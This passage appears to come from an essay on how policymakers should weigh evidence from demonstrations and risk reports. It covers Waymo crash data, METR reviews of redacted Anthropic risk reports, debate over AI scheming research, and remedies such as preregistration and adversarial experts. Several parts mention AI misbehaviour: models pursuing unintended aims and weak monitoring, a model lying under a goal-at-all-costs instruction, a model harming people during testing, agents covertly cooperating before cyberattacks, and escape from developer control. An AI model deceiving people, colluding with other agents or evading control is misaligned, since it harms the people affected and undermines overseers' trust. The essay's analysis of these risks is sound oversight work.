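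Outsiders would need to check the human crash rate first. It varies with the road, the time of day and the weather, so what counts as "comparable" depends on choices that Waymo's analysts made. People also fail to report many minor crashes, and adding too many back to the human total would make the cars look safer than they are. But the estimated human rate would have to be more than five times too high to erase the cars' whole advantage. An error that large is unlikely, so the finding that the cars have fewer injury crashes seems fairly reliable, even if the 82% figure is wrong.

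The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have only about three over the distance Waymo analysed. A comparison based on so few events could easily be off by a factor of two. Anyone using the record to argue that the cars save lives needs either more miles or good evidence that fewer injuries lead to proportionally fewer deaths.

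An outsider would also want to know how many of the miles were driven with the current software and on the kind of road where the cars will drive next. Injury counts leave out some behaviour that regulators care about. The same Fortune article describes several Waymo cars entering a closed construction zone on a freeway, after which California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, so the incident would not appear in an injury count.

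Outsiders can make many of these checks because crashes happen on public roads. Police, insurers and the people in the other car have records that Waymo doesn't control, and federal rules require operators to report crashes. By contrast, most evidence about advanced AI models stays inside the companies that develop them.

### What changes when someone sees the rest

A few outsiders have read both the public and the private version of a developer's evidence. Anthropic removes parts of its risk reports before publishing them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, which tests advanced AI models, assesses the fuller internal version of the August 2026 report. Misalignment here means a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

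Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Jurkovic and colleagues thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of the company's training or safeguards. Examples missing from the public version led them to judge Anthropic's monitoring of its models weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report could therefore agree with its conclusion but put too much trust in the monitoring. That would matter as soon as a more capable model arrived, because keeping the risk low would then depend on the monitoring instead of the model's limited ability.

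A second case is how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares the two versions. In the public one, the company said that AI had made the work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Nothing in the public sentence was false, but it would also fit a speed-up of 1.3, and a policymaker who imagined something like that would have been badly misled.

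The difference matters for a safety threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason, and a policymaker who worries about a race between developers might approve, but readers can't tell whether the missing evidence would also have embarrassed Anthropic.

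As a partial solution, METR negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether its findings depended on the missing parts. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Officials could ask for the same from any company that gives a closed briefing. A company can say "our conclusion depends heavily on material we can't show you" without revealing secrets, and the audience would then know not to treat the visible part as the whole case.

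An outside review deserves less weight if the company can block its publication. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review, though it removed nothing and obtained only minor changes. Readers can still give that review considerable weight because METR disclosed the terms, and because reviewers who only wanted to please the company would be unlikely to have written it. In May, METR (2026) had also found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. But readers can't tell from published criticism whether any company has ever blocked a harsher review.

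Trusting a reviewer also has a drawback, because other researchers can't find METR's mistakes if it reports only a verdict. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that safety standards can't develop if they rest on opaque judgment. She writes that companies rarely make structured claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the tests. Giving a trusted reviewer access is a good substitute for publication only when secrecy is necessary.

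### How strict to be

People who study AI risk disagree about how much proof policymakers should wait for, though it seems sensible to demand the number of trials behind every alarming story.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue for strictness in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compare research on AI scheming, in which a system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. One celebrated chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water" and then "bird" on seeing a swan. Nobody could tell from the anecdote alone whether she had invented a name for the swan or had noticed a bird and some water.

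Many people changed their minds about the apes after seeing a fuller record. Herbert Terrace's team analysed more than 19,000 combinations of signs by another chimpanzee, Nim, and found from video that he had often copied what his teachers had just signed. People had picked the best examples, which looked like sentences, from thousands of combinations that did not.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming, which they say relies too much on striking anecdotes, uses too few control conditions, lacks clear theory, and often describes models as if they had human motives. Several of these researchers worked at AISI, so it would be hard to argue that they ignore dangerous capabilities. If a model lies after a researcher tells it to pursue a goal at all costs, a control condition would show how often it lies without that instruction. An official who hears only about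 the lie may support a rule against the wrong danger, and may trust researchers' next warning less if this one turns out to be wrong.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make the opposing argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They value evidence, but argue that requiring too much of it before regulating leads policymakers to neglect risks that are new, hard to measure or visible mainly to the companies. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more evidence as a way to delay rules. AI developers decide what outsiders can study, so a government that refuses to act until outsiders have proof may give developers a reason to keep them from finding it.

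They propose that governments first use regulation to gather evidence about AI risks, then decide on stronger measures. Their 15 goals for this regulation include incident reports, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Both call for better evidence, and Casper and colleagues never argue that a striking anecdote is good science. The harder disagreement is over what to do while the evidence is poor, and it depends on whether acting too late would do more harm than taking the wrong action.

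A simple calculation makes this clearer. Suppose a rule would prevent a harm if the danger is real and would be wasted if it is not. The rule is worth adopting when

probability that the danger is real > cost of the rule / cost of the harm

If the harm would be 100 times as great as the burden of a reporting requirement, a 1% chance of danger is enough to justify the requirement. A ban whose burden is half as great as the harm needs a 50% chance. With the likelihood ratio of 1.12 from the earlier example, a legislator who starts at 5% and watches one alarming success chosen from ten attempts should move to 5.6%. The demonstration shouldn't change either decision, because both probabilities are above the 1% needed for the reporting requirement and below the 50% needed for the ban.

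A harm such as a disabled model escaping its developer's control might be impossible to reverse, which favours acting early. But rules can be hard to reverse too, and a hastily written licensing system could protect the largest developers for decades. People who agree completely about a demonstration may still disagree about these risks.

The calculation does suggest using separate standards for belief and action. Officials can be strict about what they believe and still act on modest evidence when adopting measures that impose little burden. They should be as strict with reassuring evidence as with alarming evidence. A company that dismisses an alarming example as anecdotal can't reasonably offer a smooth demo as proof that its product is safe.

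Choosing evidence-gathering as the compromise can delay stronger measures. American tobacco companies promised in 1954 to fund research on smoking and health, and the promise of further research helped them for years. A reporting rule should therefore specify which results would trigger a stronger measure and when officials will review them.

### Which remedies work

Nobody appears to have tested any remedy on officials watching AI demonstrations. The best evidence comes from medicine, laboratory experiments and a few AI tests.

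Strong evidence supports fixing the tasks and the measure of success in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome beforehand, 2 of 25 (8%) did. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because better routine care may have left later treatments less room to help. But the size of the drop suggests that many of the earlier researchers had been free to choose a flattering outcome after seeing the data. A company could similarly send a committee its tasks, number of runs and definition of success a week before a briefing.

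Letting the audience choose the tasks takes less effort. At Teddington in 1961, a refusal to try new Russian texts revealed that a translation demonstration was staged. But visitors often ask for things that a chatbot does well, such as a speech, and they may not know the right answer to a harder question. Staff could instead prepare twenty tasks from the office's real work, with answers, and pick ten at random in front of the presenter. Nine successes out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate from about 55% to nearly 100%. Ten tasks are therefore enough to identify a poor product, but far too few to show that failures are rare.

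Independent tests can measure rates that no briefing could establish, and they sometimes turn up problems before anyone has written up a conclusion. Anthropic missed the fourth of its security incidents in its own first scan and found it while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Independent tests can still do harm. Mythos 5 affected real people and organizations during AISI's own testing, and the institute has since stopped giving models internet access by default in such tests. A government test also doesn't help the public much if officials keep the method secret. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House decided not to release its framework for evaluating advanced AI.

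It takes presenters almost no effort to disclose how many attempts they made. In the experiments on selection neglect and on fund advertisements, simple reminders about the unseen cases reduced or removed the error. Because people forget figures faster than stories, a presenter could also show a typical run instead of the best one.

US advertising law already requires one kind of disclosure. In *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1965), the Supreme Court considered television commercials that showed a razor shaving sandpaper clean moments after someone applied the company's shaving cream. The "sandpaper" was a sheet of plexiglass covered with sand. Real sandpaper of that kind could be shaved, but only after soaking for about 80 minutes. The Court held that it is deceptive to tell viewers they are seeing proof of a claim when they are seeing an undisclosed mock-up, even if the claim is true. An advertiser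 may still use mashed potato as ice cream in a dinner scene, as long as the commercial doesn't offer its appearance as proof of anything about the ice cream.

That rule fits Google's staged Gemini video of 2023 rather well, but it would do less about most showcases. A real shave that worked once in ten tries would satisfy the rule, because it doesn't require an advertiser to mention the nine failures. The rule also may not apply to a briefing for legislators, since American courts broadly protect people who petition the government. Enforcement was also slow. The Federal Trade Commission brought its complaint in 1960, five years before the Court's decision.

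An opposing expert can ask for whatever the presenter left out. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested something close to this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges answered difficult questions about a story they weren't allowed to read. They chose correctly 74% of the time when a single expert who had read the story argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and 84% of the time when two experts argued for opposing answers.

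A ten-point gain justifies adding a second expert. But both experts had access to the full story and could show the judge passages that the software had verified as genuine. A critic at a closed demonstration usually sees only what the officials see. To get the same benefit, a committee would have to make the company give the critic the full logs beforehand, including those from failed runs.
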